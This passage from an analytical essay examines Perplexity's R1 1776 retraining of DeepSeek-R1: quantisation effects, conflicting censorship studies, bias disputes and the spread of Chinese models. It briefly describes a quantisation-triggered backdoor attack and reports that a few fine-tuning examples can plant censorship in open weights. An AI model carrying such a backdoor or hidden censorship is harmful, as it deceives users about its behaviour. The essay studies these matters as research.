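Quantisation rounds parameters. A common 8-bit method divides the range of values in a group of parameters into equal steps and stores each parameter as the number of the nearest step. If the largest value in the group is 1, there are 127 steps between 0 and 1, each about 0.0079 wide.

Suppose retraining raises a parameter from 0.300 to 0.302. Multiplying these values by 127 gives 38.1 and 38.35, which both round to step 38. The computer then uses 38/127, or about 0.299, in both cases, so the change is lost. If Perplexity's retraining worked through many small changes like this one, rounding might erase enough of them for the censorship to return.

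Rager and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause, and the arithmetic gives some reason to doubt it. Rounding exaggerates some changes instead of erasing them. If retraining raises a parameter from 0.302 to 0.304, the stored value moves from step 38 to step 39, a jump about four times as large as the real change. A change of 0.002 crosses a rounding boundary about a quarter of the time. Over many parameters, the exaggerated changes should roughly offset the erased ones, so rounding mostly adds noise to the retraining rather than systematically reversing it.

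If the retrained model still had a fairly strong tendency to skip its reasoning, it may have been close enough to refusing that a little noise at the start of the trace could make it give a censored stock reply again.

Security research shows that rounding can change a model's behaviour in quite specific ways. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira and colleagues, 2025), which Rager and colleagues cite, describes an attack in which someone trains a model to behave normally at full precision but misbehave once it is quantised. The attacker has to engineer this effect deliberately, so the paper does not show that it often happens by accident.

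### Conflicting results on the API and the 70B models

Rager and colleagues saw censorship through Perplexity's API, but Naseh and colleagues found none when they sent it 10,030 prompts in English. Naseh and colleagues do not give the date of their test. They may well have run it after the repair, since they list websites they consulted on 23 April 2025 and the two OpenAI models they used to judge the answers came out that month. But they could also have collected the answers weeks before judging them, in which case the two results would be hard to reconcile.

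The findings on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Perplexity retrained to make R1 1776-70B, differ more. Rager and colleagues found that it refused topics in every politically sensitive group they listed, which fits the high censorship score Perplexity reported for it. But Naseh and colleagues found that only 0.15% of its replies were censored.

The two teams also disagree about what the censorship looked like. In a sample that Rager and colleagues examined, the model left its reasoning trace empty in 96% of refusals. Naseh and colleagues found a few censored replies, and in all of them the model wrote some reasoning before refusing or giving a stock reply.

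Different questions could explain part of the conflict. Naseh and colleagues took most of theirs from Reddit and Twitter, while Rager and colleagues had the model write requests about topics it had listed as sensitive. But the prompts from Naseh and colleagues had all triggered censorship in the full R1, and many covered the same subjects, including Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. The software that ran the model may also have handled the start of the reasoning trace differently, though there is no direct evidence of this.

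This conflict also affects the rounding explanation, because erasing Perplexity's changes could only restore censorship that the model had before retraining. If DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model censored almost nothing, the refusals in the 8-bit copy need another explanation. Asking 8-bit and 16-bit copies of both models the same questions, with the same software, would show whether quantisation restored old censorship or caused the refusals in some other way.

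## The dispute over "unbiased" and over Chinese open-weight models

Perplexity's claim that R1 1776 is "unbiased" drew two opposite complaints. Some users on Hugging Face said the company had replaced a Chinese political slant with an American one, while the China Media Project said too much of the Chinese slant remained. Both complaints could be right, because a model may favour American positions on some subjects or in some languages and Chinese positions in others.

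### The charge of Western bias

The retraining can be defended on practical grounds even if the resulting model isn't neutral. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* notes that Chinese models may be less useful abroad for some purposes because they avoid subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Even a somewhat slanted answer may help a user more than a stock reply.

The China Media Project read the "1776" in the model's name as a "declaration of liberty", implying that Perplexity had freed the model from its roots in an authoritarian system. Some critics saw the name itself as evidence of bias. In *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance*, Charleyxiao wrote that Perplexity seemed intent on imposing a "Western-centric narrative", and added that DeepSeek had not overcome its own bias either. A longer blog post by charleyhut, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency*,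 makes the same argument in much the same words, so the two are probably the same person.

Neither text quotes an answer from R1 1776. In the post *severe ethical red flags*, which doesn't quote one either, alan12321 accused Perplexity of training the model on "unverified anti-China narratives" and wanted the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, to audit the data. The post also accused Perplexity of violating the Apache licence, although the company had released the model under the MIT licence. Another user replied that alan12321 had given no examples.

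The critics have a stronger case when they ask to see the training data. Perplexity has not disclosed who wrote the 40,000 answers, so outsiders cannot rule out that the answers favour American positions. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and is not the removable filter over a neutral core that people often imagine. Perplexity therefore could not get an impartial model just by removing DeepSeek's censorship, and had to teach the model new habits that somebody chose.

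DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776 are not necessarily equally biased. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is a question of fact, and a model that answers it correctly is more informative than one that refuses. The charge of Western bias is more serious on questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether Taiwan should become formally independent.

### The charge that the retraining did too little

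The China Media Project could point to actual answers, including the Chinese-language replies on Taiwan and Xinjiang. It also argued that propaganda involves more than withholding information. Its *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) reports that an "uncensored" version of R1 no longer refused a question about Taiwan but still repeated the official framing that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

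Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a model that the Californian company Bespoke Labs trained using R1, mixed the two styles. When the China Media Project asked about Taiwan, the model's answer recommended an open mind and respect for differing perspectives, then immediately stated that Taiwan was an integral part of Chinese territory.

The slant may also affect subjects that no list of censored topics would include. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes tests of models from ten companies in several languages. The models subtly guided users on religion, culture, China's reputation and the principles of international relations, as well as on well-known sensitive topics. A question about whether governments should comment on each other's human rights records might fall outside Perplexity's 300 or so topics, yet the answer could still follow Beijing's line.

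In Perplexity's defence, no retraining can cover every subject, and the China Media Project itself found most of the English answers more nuanced than before. Some of the failures may also have come from a faulty quantised copy of the model. But these points support calling the model less censored, which is a more modest claim than calling it unbiased.

The China Media Project also objected that no standards specify whether companies must retrain such models or how they should do it. Retraining is expensive, so companies have a reason to skip it. The group asked American and European policymakers to consider whether voluntary measures were enough, or whether "more formal frameworks" should ensure that AI systems reflect diverse facts and perspectives.

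Under such a framework, someone would have to decide which answers are acceptable, and a government that prescribed what models must say about Taiwan would be copying part of China's approach. A disclosure rule would avoid much of this problem. It could require companies that host a Chinese model to state whether they had retrained it and to publish their test results in each language, without dictating the answers.

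### American models as a standard of neutrality

Naseh and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini-high as their reference for measuring bias, which assumes that an American model is roughly neutral about China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested eight models from American companies and two from DeepSeek in March 2026 and published the results in July.

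The Oversight Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, it asked about a named leader, a public office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It sent each model every request five times, in English.

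Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

DeepSeek's censorship of criticism of China cannot explain this gap. China accounted for one fifth of the requests about restrictive governments, and DeepSeek supplied one fifth of the models. Even if both DeepSeek models had refused everything about China, those refusals would have contributed only 4 of the 34 percentage points.

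Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports results for individual models that show the pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for one criticising Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five flyers about Xi. But Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no flyers or limericks about any government, so American companies can evidently build models without these refusals.

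The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Some models mentioned the law, as when Gemini 3 Pro declined to violate Thailand's ban on insulting the king, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. Concern for protesters' safety could produce the same pattern without any sympathy for the governments. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. When they advised against protesting a restrictive government, they often cited danger or legal risk rather than praising that government. The study is good evidence that some American models are less willing to criticise repressive governments, but it does not show that they favour those governments.

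The Board did not test R1 1776 or o3-mini-high, but its results expose a weakness in using an American model as the reference. If the reference model's answers leave out criticism of Xi, a blunt but accurate answer from R1 1776 will differ from them and may look biased. Even if the two models' answers closely agreed, that would not prove R1 1776 is neutral, because both could be biased in the same way.

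The Board's method avoids this problem because it involves making the same request about different governments and needs no reference model. Applied to R1 1776, it would show whether the model satirises an American president as readily as a Chinese one. It works less well for judging the content of answers, since equal treatment is not always accurate. For example, it would be inaccurate to describe press freedom in China and Japan in the same terms.

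#### Disputes that do not involve China

Perplexity, Microsoft, and Naseh and colleagues all drew their political questions from subjects that are sensitive in China, so their results cannot show whether R1 1776 is neutral on abortion, gun control or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The closest evidence is about the original R1, whose answers about American politics did not stand out in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's comparison.

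Perplexity's retraining may not have changed R1 1776's answers on American politics, because it targeted Chinese subjects. But training on one subject can affect answers on others. When Naseh and colleagues trained their small model to censor answers about Taiwan, it also began to censor more answers on other topics that are sensitive in China. A separate test would be needed to find out whether something similar happened to R1 1776's answers on American politics, since the removal of refusals about Tiananmen Square isn't evidence either way.

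### Open weights can also help people add censorship

Perplexity used its access to the weights to remove political restrictions, but others can use the same access to add them. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored replies to make a small model censor almost all its answers about Taiwan.

The researchers found that ten of R1's censored template answers, picked at random, were enough to make the model censor 82% of its answers about Taiwan. When they replaced all ten with the same refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%. They suggest that a fixed sentence is easier for a model to learn than a varied set of replies.

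Someone could use the same method to restore Beijing's restrictions to R1 1776, or add another government's, and then publish the altered copy as an improved version. Users would notice only if they tested it on the right subject. But a model as large as R1 1776 could need a quite different number of examples.

Adding censorship is probably easier than removing it well. A censor can train a model to give the same reply to every question, while Perplexity needed different, factual answers on hundreds of subjects. But Perplexity has not shown that it needed all 40,000 examples, so comparing that number with ten exaggerates the difference.

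#### Repeating the work for each new model

Retraining is also expensive. Naseh and colleagues point out that academic researchers lack the resources to post-train a model of nearly 700 billion parameters. Their method, which supplies the start of the reasoning trace, requires no training, but whoever runs the model has to apply it to each question.

DeepSeek's next version of R1, R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, showed why one round of retraining may not last. SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that tests how models handle controversial subjects, asked several Chinese models 50 questions that are sensitive in China and used another model to classify the answers as complete, evasive or refused. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 answered 52% of the questions completely, the original R1 answered 30%, and R1-0528 answered 2%, or one question.

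According to the China Media Project, R1-0528 was about as open in English as the original R1, or slightly more so. DeepSeek therefore appears to have tightened its restrictions mainly in Chinese, the language in which R1 1776 had performed worst. The group suspects that DeepSeek's success brought closer government attention, since 72 local governments in China were adapting its models by the end of February 2025. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the timing.

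Anyone who wanted R1-0528's better reasoning without its restrictions would have to retrain the new model. Perplexity could reuse its training examples, although they might not work as well against stronger censorship. Other developers would have to write their own, because Perplexity did not publish its data.

#### Nvidia's unretrained copy

Some companies offer R1 without retraining it. Nvidia announced on 30 January 2025 that it would offer R1 through its NIM software, at $4,500 a year for each Nvidia processor. When the China Media Project tested Nvidia's version, which had apparently not been retrained, one answer described Taiwan's reunification with China as "an unstoppable trend no force can prevent". Nvidia declined to comment.

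Nvidia's product information describes trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and leaves it to developers to adapt the model. This lets customers choose their own changes and is reasonable for a customer who wants R1 to write code, but they need to know what they are adapting. Nvidia warned only that R1 contained "societal biases" from text collected on the internet. The China Media Project called this warning misleading because it makes political restrictions look accidental.

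Smaller developers may find it harder to remove Chinese propaganda from these models. Global Voices' *DeepSeek and the digital battleground* (2025) quotes a China Media Project researcher who asked what hope start-ups in the Global South had if well-funded technology companies were struggling to do so. Many developers now build on Chinese models, and *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) cites the growing number of derived models as one reason to study Chinese political influence abroad.

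### Whether censorship slows adoption

The reporter Wenhao Ma argues in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) that censorship has not stopped Chinese models from spreading. When the Chinese company Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in 2023, observers predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from competing with Western ones. DeepSeek and other companies have since built models that compete internationally.

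The strongest support for Ma's view is developers' use of Chinese models. By March 2026 they had made more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Luong, an analyst at a US congressional commission on relations with China, links this growth to low prices and published weights, and describes a loop in which wider use leads to improvements, which lead to still wider use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also stresses that the models are free to deploy and customise.

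An East Asia Forum article, summarised in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), is less optimistic about Chinese models. It calls censorship a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions and argues that many governments and users distrust the models. It acknowledges that developers often adopt them to save money, but says most large companies buy from American providers or use the major American cloud platforms, where Chinese models have made much less headway. It reports that downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026.

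The download figures compare a full year with half a year. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 70 million downloads, a fall of roughly 59% rather than the 80% in the raw figures. That is still a steep decline, but censorship may not be the reason. The novelty of DeepSeek's app may have worn off, or users may have moved to better products. Download counts also exclude people who run Chinese models on their own computers.

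Australia, South Korea and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices over security and its handling of personal data, according to Global Voices. These bans are therefore also weak evidence about censorship.

The two articles are easier to reconcile if we separate developers from consumers and large companies. Chinese models have done well among people who download weights and build on them, while American companies have kept their lead among visitors to chatbot websites. RAND (2026) found that American models dominated this market even as monthly visits to the major American and Chinese sites rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025.

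Neither article separates the effect of censorship on adoption from the effects of price, quality and security. Ma's evidence shows that censorship has not prevented widespread adoption, but adoption might have been wider without it. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never see a political answer, so its choice is weak evidence of whether users accept the censorship.

### Whether China will keep releasing weights

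Perplexity's approach works only if Chinese companies continue to publish their models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists low training costs, international prestige and influence, and the chance to undercut the revenue of American AI companies as reasons for them to do so.

Open-weight models may also pose little threat to Beijing at home. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that the released models already have some political restrictions built in, and that running the most capable ones at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. Anyone in China who used one to organise opposition would do so under close surveillance.

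Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If they don't, users abroad could use them only through services the developers control, and outside companies could no longer retrain them as Perplexity retrained R1. People who already have R1 1776 could still run, alter and share it.
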